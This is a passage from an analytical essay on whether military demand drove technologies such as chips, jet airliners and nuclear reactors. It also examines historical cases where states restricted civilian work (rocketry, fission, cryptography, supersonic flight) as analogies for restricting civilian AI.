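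This explanation relies on hindsight, since an official in 1958 could not have known that Kilby's circuit would beat the Air Force's preferred approach. ARPANET also fits it poorly, because the network succeeded without a customer for the finished product, and nobody had specified the uses that made it important. But ARPANET's first step was modest, connecting computers that already worked. Even a partly finished network could be useful, whereas a nuclear aircraft was useless unless it was light enough to fly.

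### When civilian demand overtook military demand

The government's share of all semiconductor purchases peaked at 48% in 1960 and fell to 6% by 1973, according to Slomovic. *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (Ruttan, 2006) puts defence-related purchases at almost 80% in 1960, but Slomovic's table is the better guide because it draws on shipments recorded by the Department of Commerce. On those figures, the government was never the majority buyer of all semiconductors between 1955 and 1977. It was the dominant buyer only of integrated circuits, the newest product, and only until about 1966.

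Makers of the most expensive computers depended on the government for longer. Federal agencies still bought more than 40% of the most powerful class of machine in 1972, but their share had fallen to just over 13% by 1980. Depending on that market was risky. Cray Computer, one of supercomputer designer Seymour Cray's companies, found no buyer for its newest machine after the Cold War and went bankrupt in 1995.

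As civilian sales grew, companies designed their products for civilian customers. In 1971 Intel introduced the microprocessor, which puts a computer's central processing unit on one chip, and the first demand came from makers of electronic calculators. The military wanted chips that could tolerate unusual temperatures and radiation and that would stay available for the whole life of a weapon. Most manufacturers had come to find military orders too small and unpredictable to be worth filling. By the late 1970s many military chips were well behind commercial ones.

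The Pentagon responded in about 1980 with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) programme. It first expected to spend about $200 million, but the cost rose to nearly $900 million over ten years. The first phase was supposed to improve fivefold on the best laboratory chips of the time, and the second to improve twentyfold on the first.

Assessments of the results differ. Slomovic, writing before the programme ended, reported that the first phase had met its technical goals. Mowery says the programme as a whole failed to meet its objectives. Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) says it produced no major advances, but credits it with encouraging companies to do more long-term research. The chips had trouble reaching weapons. By 1988 only one system, the F-111D aircraft, was receiving new electronic cards that used them. Contractors blamed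 weapons managers for avoiding untried parts, and the new chips were also still expensive compared with older ones.

VHSIC gave companies much less reason to take part than the early chip orders had. The Pentagon restricted commercial use of the results because it feared the Soviet Union would copy them. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices stayed out, partly because of these restrictions. Participating companies invested about $300 million of their own money, then objected that the rules could keep them from selling in the much larger civilian market. Some also believed prices would fall only if civilian customers bought the chips in volume. The security rules therefore kept VHSIC from repeating what had made chips cheap in the 1960s. Meanwhile, Intel developed its 80486 processor, with more than a million transistors, outside the programme.

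The same change affected programming languages. Around 1960 the Department of Defense backed COBOL, a common language for business software, and required the general-purpose computers it bought to support the language. Because the department bought so much custom software, its backing helped COBOL spread through civilian business. In 1984 it introduced another language, Ada, for all its own software and hoped that commercial developers would adopt it too, but few did. The department's spending on software had grown enormously since the 1960s, but the civilian market had grown so much that developers could ignore the department's preference.

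The Department of Defense now buys less than 1% of the world's chips by value, according to American Affairs, and most of its current weapons use old chip designs. About two-thirds of its chip spending goes on parts with feature sizes between 90 and 350 nanometres, while the most advanced factories work at about 3 nanometres. Newer military systems that rely on AI will need the most advanced chips, which manufacturers now develop mainly for civilian customers.

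## Would these technologies have come without military demand?

The military funded computers, chips and nuclear reactors early, but that does not show when they would have arrived without that funding. The economist Vernon Ruttan tried to judge this for six "general-purpose technologies", which change products and productivity across many industries: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and the space industries. In a 2006 lecture on his book, he concluded that without military research and purchases, commercial development of each would have been "substantially delayed".

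Ruttan claimed that most of the six technologies would have arrived later without military demand. Brauer (2007), in *Review article*, quotes his estimate that the internet might have taken "at least another decade". The exception was nuclear power, which Ruttan thought nobody would have developed at all.

His account of the Boeing 707 shows what such a delay might involve. In the late 1940s Boeing's engineers were considering a jet airliner, but the company doubted that early sales would cover the cost of developing one. It then solved that problem by winning an Air Force contract for a jet tanker to refuel bombers in flight. The 747 began with a design for a military transport that Boeing had entered in a 1965 competition, which Lockheed won. In both cases an airline market already existed or was expected, and the military helped with the expensive early stage.

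Ruttan doubted that defence buying would produce such technologies again. Purchases had fallen to less than half their 1985 peak, and the armed forces wanted equipment for shorter-term missions. Mergers had also cut the number of contractors with sales above $1 billion from fifteen in 1993 to four in 1996. He thought it "may" take a major war to mobilise the necessary resources again.

Ruttan was equally sure that private firms could not do the job, because they can rarely wait ten or twenty years for a return on their money. Frontier AI counts against this, since companies now pay for most of its development. But he also noted that DARPA had supported AI research since the early 1960s, so the field had already received decades of public money when the companies entered it.

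### The missing comparison

Robert Higgs objected in a review, *Higgs on Government Programs and Economic Growth*, that Ruttan had apparently chosen the cases in his book because he knew the government had been important in them. Such cases can show that military money sometimes speeds up a technology, but not how often it does. Brauer names technologies that a fairer sample might have included, such as the standard shipping container, which civilians developed and armies later used. He also cites the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, which had produced no general-purpose technology.

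Higgs's other objection is about opportunity cost, or what the same money and people would have achieved elsewhere. Suppose a military programme brings forward by ten years a technology worth $3 billion a year to civilians. Ignoring interest, the gain is $30 billion. If the same engineers could instead have brought forward by ten years a technology worth $4 billion a year, the country has lost $10 billion in commercial terms. Ruttan's histories describe only technologies that engineers did develop. He accepted that military research had imposed "very heavy opportunity costs", but did not calculate them. He also doubted that rigorous statistical evidence on the economic effects of military research existed, or perhaps ever could.

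Higgs, who favours free markets, expected inventors to find enough promising ideas without the government's help. He didn't support this with a counterfactual, and neither did Ruttan for his claim about the delay.

Brauer tried to supply the missing comparison by looking for civilian alternatives, and some of his examples are strong:

- Dutch shipbuilders kept stores of interchangeable parts in the 1600s, long before American armouries used them to mass-produce guns.
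- Working digital computers existed in both the United States and Germany in 1941.
- The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, took over some of ARPA's network research in the 1980s, and Brauer asks why it could not have funded such work from the start.
- The Vanguard rocket, which came from weather research, put a satellite into orbit only six weeks after a rocket based on an Army missile. (Vanguard was still a project of a naval laboratory, so it is an imperfect example of a civilian route.)

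Brauer also argues that military buyers may have steered technologies in the wrong direction. German airships had carried about 40,000 passengers by 1914, but airships proved too vulnerable to gunfire in the First World War. Brauer suggests that without the war people might now travel in them, which is hard to believe given how much faster aeroplanes became. Nuclear reactors are a better example. According to Ruttan, seven prototype commercial nuclear plants with various designs were running in 1962, but within a few years the industry had settled on two light-water types. The first American light-water plant followed from the Navy's choice of a light-water reactor for its submarines, and that design may not have been the best one for power stations.

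*Is war necessary for economic growth? A review, and some aviation history* (José Luis Ricón, 2015) adds evidence from early aviation. The US War Department gave the scientist Samuel Langley $50,000 to build an aircraft, which crashed, while the Wright brothers paid for their own and flew it in 1903. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both began work on jet engines without government money. The British Air Ministry at first thought Whittle's proposal too radical.

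One of Ricón's cases suggests that public money can also replace private money. Aircraft manufacturers in California supported a plan for the government to pay for a wind tunnel at a local university, but did not want to pay for it themselves. They later began to build their own when they had no alternative. Had the government paid, a historian might have credited the government with a tunnel that the companies could afford to build.

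These examples weaken the claim that only armed forces could have started the technologies. They are weaker evidence against Ruttan's claim about delay, because an inventor with a working prototype may still wait years for a buyer. Both governments supported jet engines once prototypes existed, and Ruttan thinks that military research and orders greatly sped up the change to commercial jets.

### Lasting effects where the wartime money went

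The wartime research contracts allow a more systematic comparison because some places and technologies received much more money than others. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected records of all 2,254 contracts from OSRD, the wartime research agency. Using these and other records, including some from the atomic bomb project, they identified 3,137 patented inventions that the programme had funded. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

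They divided the country into "clusters", each of which is one field of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. They then calculated what share of each cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 came from OSRD money. Their main equation, for each year from 1930 to 1970, is:

log(patents in the cluster) = β × log(OSRD share) + a constant for the cluster + a constant for the year

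The cluster constant removes permanent differences between clusters, such as Boston always having more inventors than a farming county. The year constant removes changes that affected every cluster. β, estimated separately for each year, then measures whether clusters with a larger OSRD share grew faster than those with a smaller one.

Before 1940 they did not. Patenting rose during the war in the clusters that received the most money, dipped when the war ended, and then grew for decades. Gross and Sampat report that a doubling of the OSRD share went with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. (They appear to read the coefficient as the effect of a doubling. In a log-log equation, a coefficient of 0.3 means that a doubling goes with about 23% more patents.) In Middlesex, home of the Radiation Laboratory, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and fell afterwards,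 but by 1965 they were more than ten times their pre-war level.

As the clusters grew, new companies appeared and existing ones moved in from other places and fields. Most of the growth did not come from the wartime contractors or from patents that cited wartime inventions. Growth was similar in clusters that received much government research money after the war and in those that received little. Gross and Sampat conclude that the contracts created concentrations of skilled people and firms that then grew without further help.

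OSRD might have chosen places and technologies that were about to grow anyway. This is less likely because trends were similar before 1940 and the agency generally chose projects for their use in the war rather than their commercial prospects. Still, electronics could have taken off after 1945 for other reasons. The effect came entirely from the 5% of counties that had produced the most patents in the 1930s. Military money therefore seems to have enlarged existing centres of invention, and there is no sign that it could create new ones elsewhere.

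A comparison between counties cannot show how much the whole country gained. If an engineer moves from Ohio to Massachusetts, the gap between the two grows even though the United States has no more engineers. Clusters that received little wartime money declined after the war, which suggests that some movement of this kind took place. Gross and Sampat's employment estimate has the same limitation. In 1980, counties with OSRD patents in an electrical industry had roughly 90% more employment in that industry than counties without them, but some of those jobs might otherwise have been in other counties.

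Gross and Sampat therefore also compared countries. After the war, patents in the fields with the most OSRD funding rose over 50% more at the American patent office than at the British and French offices, relative to other fields. This comparison is better evidence of a national effect. It shows that American invention shifted towards electronics and communications, but not how many years later radar or microwave devices would have arrived without the programme. Gross and Sampat are cautious about applying their results today because research is now larger and more international.

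### Crowding in and crowding out

Public research can crowd out private research by competing for engineers, but it can also increase it. A laboratory built for a military project can serve a commercial one, a firm that struggles to borrow may use the public money to keep a research team together, and other firms may learn from the results. Only measurement can show which effect is larger.

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) examined whether private research spending in an industry rose the year after the government paid firms in that industry to do more research. They used data on French firms and on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The industry data cover 26 countries and 26 industries from 1987 to 2009, according to their 2020 working paper.

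Simply comparing public funding with private research could mislead, because governments may help industries that are already thriving, or struggling ones. The economists therefore used only the part of public funding that they could predict from national defence research budgets. These budgets change mainly for political and military reasons, such as the end of the Cold War or the attacks of 11 September 2001. A change affects some industries far more than others. If aerospace usually receives 40% of defence research money and textiles 0.1%, the economists would predict that a $1 billion increase gives aerospace $400 million more and textiles only $1 million more. If private research then rises more in aerospace, the increase in defence spending is a likely cause.

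In the version accepted for publication, they found crowding in, with a 10% increase in government-funded research leading to 5% to 6% more privately funded research. The effect per dollar depends on the initial size of both kinds of spending. The working paper estimates that $3.03 billion of defence research in American aerospace in 2002 led to $1.95 billion of additional private research, or about 64 cents per dollar.

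The working paper also estimates that American firms spend $85 billion more on research than they would if the government funded no defence research. This figure is less certain because it uses the effects of ordinary budget changes to estimate the effect of removing the budget entirely.

Defence research also increased private research in the same industry abroad. For example, American defence spending on chemical research would raise private research by German chemical firms as well as American ones.

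One weakness of the method is that a war may lead companies to expect more weapons orders and so increase their own research, without any help from public research money. Moretti and colleagues tested for this in several ways, such as by accounting for other military spending, and concluded that it was not a major source of error. They did not compare defence research with other public research, so their results don't show which is better at encouraging private research.

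How a military customer chooses projects may matter as much as how much it spends. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell et al., 2021) studied two kinds of US Air Force competition for small firms. In the conventional kind, the Air Force specified the technology it wanted. In the open kind, firms could propose whatever they thought it might need. The study compared firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost, since the two groups should otherwise be similar.

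Winning an open competition, in which firms were free to propose ideas, made a firm more likely to attract venture capital, to patent and to win later military contracts outside the programme. Conventional competitions had no such measurable benefits for winners. But the two kinds of competition attracted different firms, with younger ones more common in the open competitions, so the freedom to propose ideas may not explain the whole difference. The results also cover only small firms over a few years, which is too short to see whether a new industry appears.

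### Why the estimates disagree

If engineers are scarce, extra private spending on research may raise their pay without producing much more research. Moretti and colleagues therefore also examined productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour, machinery and materials. They found a gain that they called "significant but not overwhelming". American defence research grew by a third between 2001 and 2004, and they estimate in the working paper that this added 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Their productivity estimates for individual French firms were too imprecise to show whether there was a gain.

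Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens reached a less favourable result for defence in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023). They examined changes since the Second World War in the research budgets of five American federal agencies, using historical records to identify changes that were not responses to the state of the economy. Increases in non-defence research raised business productivity in the long run, while defence research had no comparably clear effect. This does not prove that the effect was zero, and a missile that deters an attack may be worth its cost even if it makes no company more productive.

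The results are easier to reconcile when set out by what each study compared.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and Sampat | Places and fields with more or less wartime funding | Patents, firms and jobs | Up to four decades |
| Moretti and colleagues | Industries and firms as public research funding changed | Private research spending, then productivity | Mostly the following year |
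| Howell and co-authors | Narrow winners and losers of Air Force competitions | Venture capital, patents and military contracts | A few years |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | The American economy after changes in research budgets | Business productivity | A decade or more |

A defence contract could produce the favourable results in the first three rows and leave the fourth almost unchanged. Suppose the contract leads a company to hire 100 engineers, 80 of whom leave jobs elsewhere in the country. The company's research spending rises, it files more patents, and its town gains 100 jobs, but the country gains only 20 engineers. National productivity would rise noticeably only if the engineers achieved more together than they had apart, or if other companies learned from their work.

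The result also depends on the period studied, because most of the growth in wartime clusters came after 1950. A study that stopped in 1948 would have shown a brief surge and then a decline. But the longer the period, the more other changes could explain the result.

The wartime programme was also unusual in spending heavily on young fields such as microwave electronics, whereas an increase in a modern defence budget may mostly pay for improvements to existing weapons. Ruttan could therefore be right about a few large programmes in the 1940s and 1950s even if the average dollar of later defence research did little for the civilian economy. None of the four studies tests his claim directly, because none estimates when a particular technology would have appeared without military demand.

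### What a restriction on private work would remove

All of this evidence comes from economies in which private companies could use what they learned from military work. A restriction on civilian AI alone would prevent or limit that. If defence research works partly by encouraging companies to do their own research, the restriction would make it less effective. This is an inference, because none of the studies tests such a restriction.

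The aerospace estimate gives a rough idea of how much research a restriction could prevent. Each dollar of defence research was associated with about $1.64 of research in total. If a restriction prevented all of the additional private research, that total would fall by 39%, and the defence ministry would have to spend 64% more to make up the difference. This excludes the cost of replacing any private research that companies would have done without its money. The proportion for AI could be very different.

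If a restriction left companies free to work under military contracts, they would keep some of their staff and laboratories but have less reason to add their own money, since they could not sell the results to civilians. Chip companies made a similar complaint about the Pentagon's limits on commercial use of VHSIC technology. Moving the work into government laboratories could reduce private spending further. Moretti and colleagues measured public money that went to businesses, so their estimate gives no reason to expect the same response to research inside a closed state laboratory.

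Restricting civilian AI would help the military in some ways, such as by making engineers cheaper to hire. The estimates of crowding in already include the harm from competition for engineers in normal conditions, but they cannot be used to predict what would happen if companies left the market. Private research might also grow abroad, where the restriction would not apply, and the armed forces could learn from what foreign companies published.

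Losing the commercial industry would probably matter least for a short project with a definite goal. The Manhattan Project had no civilian market and still produced a bomb in less than four years. The loss would matter more over decades if the wartime clusters are a guide, because much of their growth came from firms that had taken no part in the original military work. A restriction could therefore move some AI research to the armed forces and still leave them with slower progress than they would have made with the same spending and a commercial industry.

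## What happened when civilian work was restricted and military work was not

Several states have restricted civilian work on a technology while their armed forces or intelligence agencies continued theirs. Five cases are documented well enough to compare the civilian and military work: German rocketry in the 1930s, physicists' papers on nuclear fission, American atomic energy after 1945, cryptography, and supersonic flight. The purposes of the restrictions ranged from guarding military secrets to protecting people from noise. None of the restrictions closed a commercial industry as large as the one that now develops AI.

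### German rocketry

Rockets were a popular craze in Germany in the late 1920s. Drivers performed stunts in rocket cars, writers published serious books on spaceflight, and enthusiasts formed small clubs to build rockets. The best-known club, the Verein für Raumschiffahrt (Society for Space Travel), opened a test site in Berlin in 1930, the Raketenflugplatz (rocket airfield). *Die „Narren von Tegel“* (Siebeneichner 2017) describes how the club's members combined research with public demonstrations to win support for a technology that many people thought far-fetched.

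The German army was interested in rockets well before anyone restricted the rocket clubs. According to Neufeld's *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, Lieutenant Colonel Karl Becker of Army Ordnance wanted solid-fuel rockets to carry chemical weapons, and liquid-fuel missiles with a longer range than heavy artillery, which the Treaty of Versailles restricted. His officers began studying solid-fuel rockets in 1929–30 and turned to liquid fuels soon afterwards. Dornberger (1963), who later ran the programme, recalled that the army could not get industry to develop rockets or persuade the various groups of inventors to concentrate their work.

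By 1932 the society was short of money and hoped the army would pay for more tests. Its demonstration launch did not impress the officers, but Wernher von Braun, a 20-year-old engineering student who belonged to the society, did. That autumn the army hired him, arranged for him to take a doctorate at the University of Berlin, and gave him a place to work at its Kummersdorf test range.

Work at the Raketenflugplatz ended in the winter of 1933–34, about a year after the Nazis took power. daviddarling.info's *Verein für Raumschiffahrt* mentions both the society's unpaid bills and a ban on rocket work outside the military. Neufeld's book *The Rocket and the Reich* describes how army officers set out to end independent rocket work because they wanted to control rocketry and keep it secret. The society was an obstacle to secrecy because it invited the public to its launches.

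Meanwhile, the army's programme grew from a handful of engineers to hundreds of people, then thousands. In 1935 the army allied with the Luftwaffe, the German air force, and in May 1937 the two opened a secret research centre at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. Their main project was a missile that could carry a one-ton warhead 270 kilometres. It first flew successfully on 3 October 1942, and the Propaganda Ministry later named it the V-2.

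The ban contributed little to this growth. The army had already been working on rockets for about four years, and it had recruited von Braun, its most valuable amateur, more than a year before the Raketenflugplatz closed. Neufeld attributes the expansion to the Nazis' reckless rearmament, the support of former artillery officers at the top of the army, and a fear, based on sketchy information, of losing a missile race with foreign powers.

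Some amateurs joined the army programme after the ban, though not always at once. Klaus Riedel, a leading engineer at the Raketenflugplatz, joined only in 1937. But there were too few amateurs to account for much of the army's effort. A restriction can move everyone it affects into military work and still explain almost none of that work. For example, if 50 amateurs had been active when the ban came and all of them had joined the army, they would have made up only 1% of a military workforce of 5,000.

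The ban and the expansion also had the same cause. The army wanted rockets, so it expanded its own programme and helped suppress all others.

Secrecy also slowed the army's own work, so when war began in 1939, Dornberger relaxed it and brought university institutes into the programme. The missile was still not ready for large-scale production until 1944, which Neufeld attributes mainly to the difficulty of building it. Petersen (2005), in *Engineering Consent*, reports that nearly 2,200 missiles fell on London and Antwerp, and that perhaps 20,000 slave labourers died at the camp complex where the missiles were made. In this case at least, the military work was far more dangerous than the civilian work the state had suppressed.

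### The silence about fission

The restriction on fission research began with scientists. In early 1939 Leo Szilard tried to persuade other physicists to stop publishing work on chain reactions, because he feared that Germany would use it to build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and in April it reported in *Nature* that each fission released several neutrons, enough in principle to sustain a chain reaction. Within days, German scientists had written to two ministries in Berlin about the possible uses of uranium, including explosives.

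In 1940 American physicists and journal editors agreed to hold back sensitive papers. Authors still submitted their work, and a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit decided whether publication should wait until after the war. The arrangement was voluntary and limited only publication, so research could continue. The American bomb programme grew because of the MAUD report and the fear of a German bomb, not because of this arrangement.

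The lack of American publications on fission may have had an effect in the Soviet Union. In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron, and reported this in an American journal. In early 1942 Flerov, then serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals in a university library. He found no response to the discovery and almost nothing about fission, and the leading American nuclear physicists seemed to have stopped publishing. He concluded that they were working on a bomb in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to do the same.

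Flerov was right, but silence was weaker evidence than he thought. Suppose he began with a 10% belief that a secret American project existed. If it did, the papers would probably disappear, say with a probability of 90%. If it did not, they might disappear anyway because the physicists were busy with other war work, say with a probability of 15%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives:

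(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.15) = 40%

The silence would have raised Flerov's estimate from 10% to 40%. But most leading American physicists were already doing war research by late 1941, many of them on radar. If that alone gave the papers a 50% chance of disappearing, his estimate should have risen only to about 17%.

The letter probably sped up the Soviet programme by a few months at most. Soviet spies in Britain had reported on the MAUD committee in the autumn of 1941, before Flerov wrote, and it is uncertain whether Stalin acted on his letter at all. The government ordered scientists to resume uranium research in September 1942 and put Igor Kurchatov in charge early in 1943. The project remained small during the war, as David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes. In the spring of 1944 Kurchatov's laboratory had fewer than 100 staff, while the American project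 employed tens of thousands. Stalin gave the bomb the highest priority only in August 1945, after Hiroshima had shown that it worked.

A restriction can thus signal that a technology is valuable, and prompt new military work in another country without any researcher moving there. How much the other government learns depends on what it already believes. With the same invented probabilities, an observer who was 90% sure of a secret project before the papers disappeared would be 98% sure afterwards. China and the United States would probably learn little from a law restricting AI, because leaders in both countries already say that the technology is vital. A government that had paid AI little attention might learn more.

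Publication can also be a signal, as the letters to Berlin in 1939 show. Silence may have misled Germany about how to build a reactor. Enrico Fermi's group found in 1940 that pure graphite could slow neutrons without absorbing too many of them, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite that was not pure enough and judged the material unsuitable. The German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since Germany never committed the resources for a bomb.

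### The atomic monopoly and the Navy's reactor

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 replaced this voluntary arrangement with a legal monopoly. It gave a new civilian-led agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), ownership of all fissionable material in the United States and nearly all the plants that could produce it. Private companies could work on reactors only as AEC contractors, and the law made information about reactors secret by default. The AEC also made the country's nuclear weapons, so military work could continue freely even though the Army no longer ran it.

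American military work then expanded, and the nuclear arsenal grew from nine weapons in 1946 to about 1,200 in 1953. But there was no private nuclear industry in 1946 for the law to close, so there was almost no civilian work to redirect to the military. The redirected share is meaningless here because the civilian effort it would be measured against was close to zero.

Congress ended much of the government's nuclear monopoly in 1954 and allowed companies to build and run reactors under licence. The weapons stockpile kept growing, to a peak of 31,255 warheads in 1967, although letting companies in should have slowed the growth if keeping them out had caused it. The first Soviet test in 1949 and the Korean War, which began the following year, explain the expansion much better than the restrictions on companies do.

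The monopoly years may have had more effect on later civilian technology. The Navy wanted a reactor small enough for a submarine, and Captain Hyman Rickover, who led its nuclear programme, chose a pressurised water reactor. In this type of reactor, ordinary water under high pressure carries heat out and slows the neutrons. The design needs enriched uranium, which the government could supply from plants it had built for the bomb.

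The AEC then gave Rickover's organisation the job of building a civilian plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Adapting the Navy's design for the reactor of the aircraft carrier USS *Enterprise* was the fastest way to do it, according to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* Builders broke ground within months and finished in less than four years. The plant began supplying electricity to a commercial grid in December 1957, according to the Naval Submarine League. Its core was larger than a submarine's and was arranged differently, with highly enriched uranium in the centre and natural uranium around it. Commercial manufacturers later extended the Navy's design.

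Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water, came to dominate civilian nuclear power, although in its early years gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to do so, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. The economist Robin Cowan explained this outcome in his 1990 study *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in*. Reactors, like chips, become cheaper as builders gain experience, so a design with an early lead attracts more buyers, which extends its lead. A better design may never get enough orders to catch up.

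Suppose the first reactor of one design costs 100, the first of a rival design costs 90, and each doubling of the number built cuts the cost of either design by 10%. If a navy pays for four reactors of the first design, its cost falls to 81, and a power company will sensibly choose it over the rival's first reactor at 90. After eight of each, however, the first design would cost about 73 and the rival about 66. The industry settles on the more expensive design even though each customer makes the best choice available.

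Cowan also gives weight to what happened after the monopoly ended. The American government subsidised light-water reactors and promoted them in Europe, and manufacturers sold early plants at a loss to establish the market, so the Navy's head start doesn't fully explain the outcome. The Navy would have wanted submarine reactors under any law, so its head start didn't depend on the monopoly. But without the monopoly, companies might have gained experience with other designs before 1954. A restriction on civilian work can affect a technology even if it adds nothing to military effort, because the most developed version when civilians return may be one designed for a military customer.

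### Cryptography

Until the 1970s, governments did most serious work on cryptography, the design of codes. Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which armies and embassies often sent by courier. Public-key cryptography removed the need to share a secret key. Each user publishes one key, which anyone can use to encode a message to them, and keeps a second key secret to decode it.

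Small numbers can show how the best-known method, RSA, works. The recipient multiplies two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes the result, 33, along with another number, 3. To send the number 4, the sender raises it to the power of 3, divides the result, 64, by 33, and transmits the remainder, 31. The recipient, whose private key is 7, raises 31 to the power of 7 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private key. With primes hundreds of digits long, nobody has found a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer.

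Researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, found these methods first and kept them secret until 1997.

| Discovery | At GCHQ | In open research | Secret lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography is possible | James Ellis, 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| The method now called RSA | Clifford Cocks, 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
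| Two people can agree a key over an open line | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |

GCHQ made little practical use of its lead, partly because the calculations were slow on the computers of the time. Researchers working in the open soon made the same discovery and turned it into products that now protect most online payments. So secret work can reach a discovery early and still be slow to develop it.

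The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, tried to limit this open research. In July 1977 one of its employees, who said he was writing as a private citizen, warned an engineers' association that its members might break arms-export rules by presenting cryptography papers to foreigners. Hellman went ahead with a conference talk that October, with the support of Stanford University's lawyers. The following year, the government imposed a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. It withdrew the order after he and his university protested. In the early 1980s the NSA settled for a voluntary system in which researchers could send it their papers before publication, and open research kept growing.

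Export rules had more effect. The United States treated strong encryption as a weapon, and for much of the 1990s it generally let companies export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits (binary digits). There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys, and a computer that tried a million a second could try them all in under 13 days. The same computer would need nearly 2,300 years to try every 56-bit key. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, used about 250 computers to break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

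American companies could sell stronger products at home, but many preferred to make one version for every market, so the export rules weakened some domestic software too. Foreign companies filled part of the gap. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The American rules don't account for all of these products, since some of the companies would have entered the market anyway. The government relaxed most of the rules in January 2000.

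There is no sign that the attempts to restrict civilian cryptography moved civilian cryptographers into the NSA, although the agency's staffing was secret and a small effect would be hard to detect. The NSA had been one of the largest employers of mathematicians in the country long before Diffie and Hellman published. It wanted restrictions because good civilian codes would make foreign messages harder to read. The attempts to control research failed, the export rules delayed some products and probably helped foreign competitors, and secret work continued throughout.

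### Supersonic flight

The United States banned civil supersonic flight for a different reason, to protect the public from noise. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves, which people on the ground hear as a loud bang. The US Air Force had been flying faster than sound since 1947, when Chuck Yeager broke the sound barrier in the experimental X-1. In 1963 President Kennedy committed the government to a supersonic airliner that would be bigger and faster than the British and French Concorde. Boeing won the contract in 1966.

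Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* describes how the physicist William Shurcliff, who founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967, campaigned against Boeing's supersonic airliner. Congress cut off the project's funding in 1971. Two years later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. The agency had been unable to identify a level of sonic boom that people would accept, and tests over American communities had provoked strong public opposition, according to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The ban did not apply to military aircraft, and NBAA, the American business aviation association, notes that supersonic military operations continued as limited exceptions.

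Judging by the aircraft developed, military supersonic work did not rise after 1971 or 1973, as it should have if civilian work had moved to defence. The B-58 bomber had reached twice the speed of sound by 1960, and the SR-71 spy plane flew at more than three times the speed of sound from the mid-1960s. The F-15 fighter was already in development before its first flight in 1972, which itself came before the ban. In 1977 President Carter cancelled the B-1A, a bomber that could fly at about twice the speed of sound, and the version the Air Force eventually bought in the 1980s was much slower. Missiles and better air defences had made speed less valuable to bombers, regardless of the ban.

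The ban was at most part of the reason civilian supersonic work declined. Boeing's project had already ended when the ban took effect, and several airlines had dropped their options to buy Concorde because it was expensive to run. Concorde flew passengers across the Atlantic until 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it. The ban probably discouraged new projects by closing the large American overland market, but high fuel use and other costs discouraged them too.

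Half a century of military supersonic flight did not leave the civilian industry ready to build supersonic airliners again. Boom Supersonic, a company in Colorado, flew its first demonstration aircraft on secondhand military engines in 2025, according to New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026). Its planned airliner needed a new engine. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022, and three other large manufacturers were not interested, so Boom decided to build the engine itself. It first ran the engine's core on 21 November 2026 and expects to test a complete engine around the middle of 2027.

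The government is now trying to repeal the ban. President Trump ordered the FAA to do so in June 2025, and a year later the agency proposed to replace the speed limit with a limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot on the pressure that a boom adds at ground level. Concorde's boom added nearly 2. At certain heights and speeds, the atmosphere bends the shock waves upwards before they reach the ground, as Boom demonstrated in February 2025. In March 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to repeal the ban, the Office of Congressman Troy Nehls announced, and a Senate committee approved it on 22 July, according to the Office of Senator John Hickenlooper. The FAA stopped taking comments on its own proposal on 17 August, and later that month the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the ban as still in force. The agency has until June 2027 to finalise noise standards under the president's order,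 and it still has to write separate rules for take-off and landing.

### How the cases compare

German rocketry is the only case in which a restriction helped move civilian researchers into military work in their own country, and its effect was small. The amateurs had little money, while the army had money to offer and needed almost exactly their skills, so some of them would have joined its work without a ban, as von Braun did.

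In rocketry, fission and cryptography, supporters of the restriction wanted to protect or control something of military value, and the atomic monopoly had a similar purpose. A state that restricts civilian work for this reason will usually continue its own, so military activity after the restriction is poor evidence that the restriction caused it. The supersonic ban avoids this problem because its purpose, like that of the AI bill Sanders and Casar proposed, was to protect the public. But it is an imperfect comparison for AI, because the armed forces had no use for a passenger jet and already use the same AI models as civilians.

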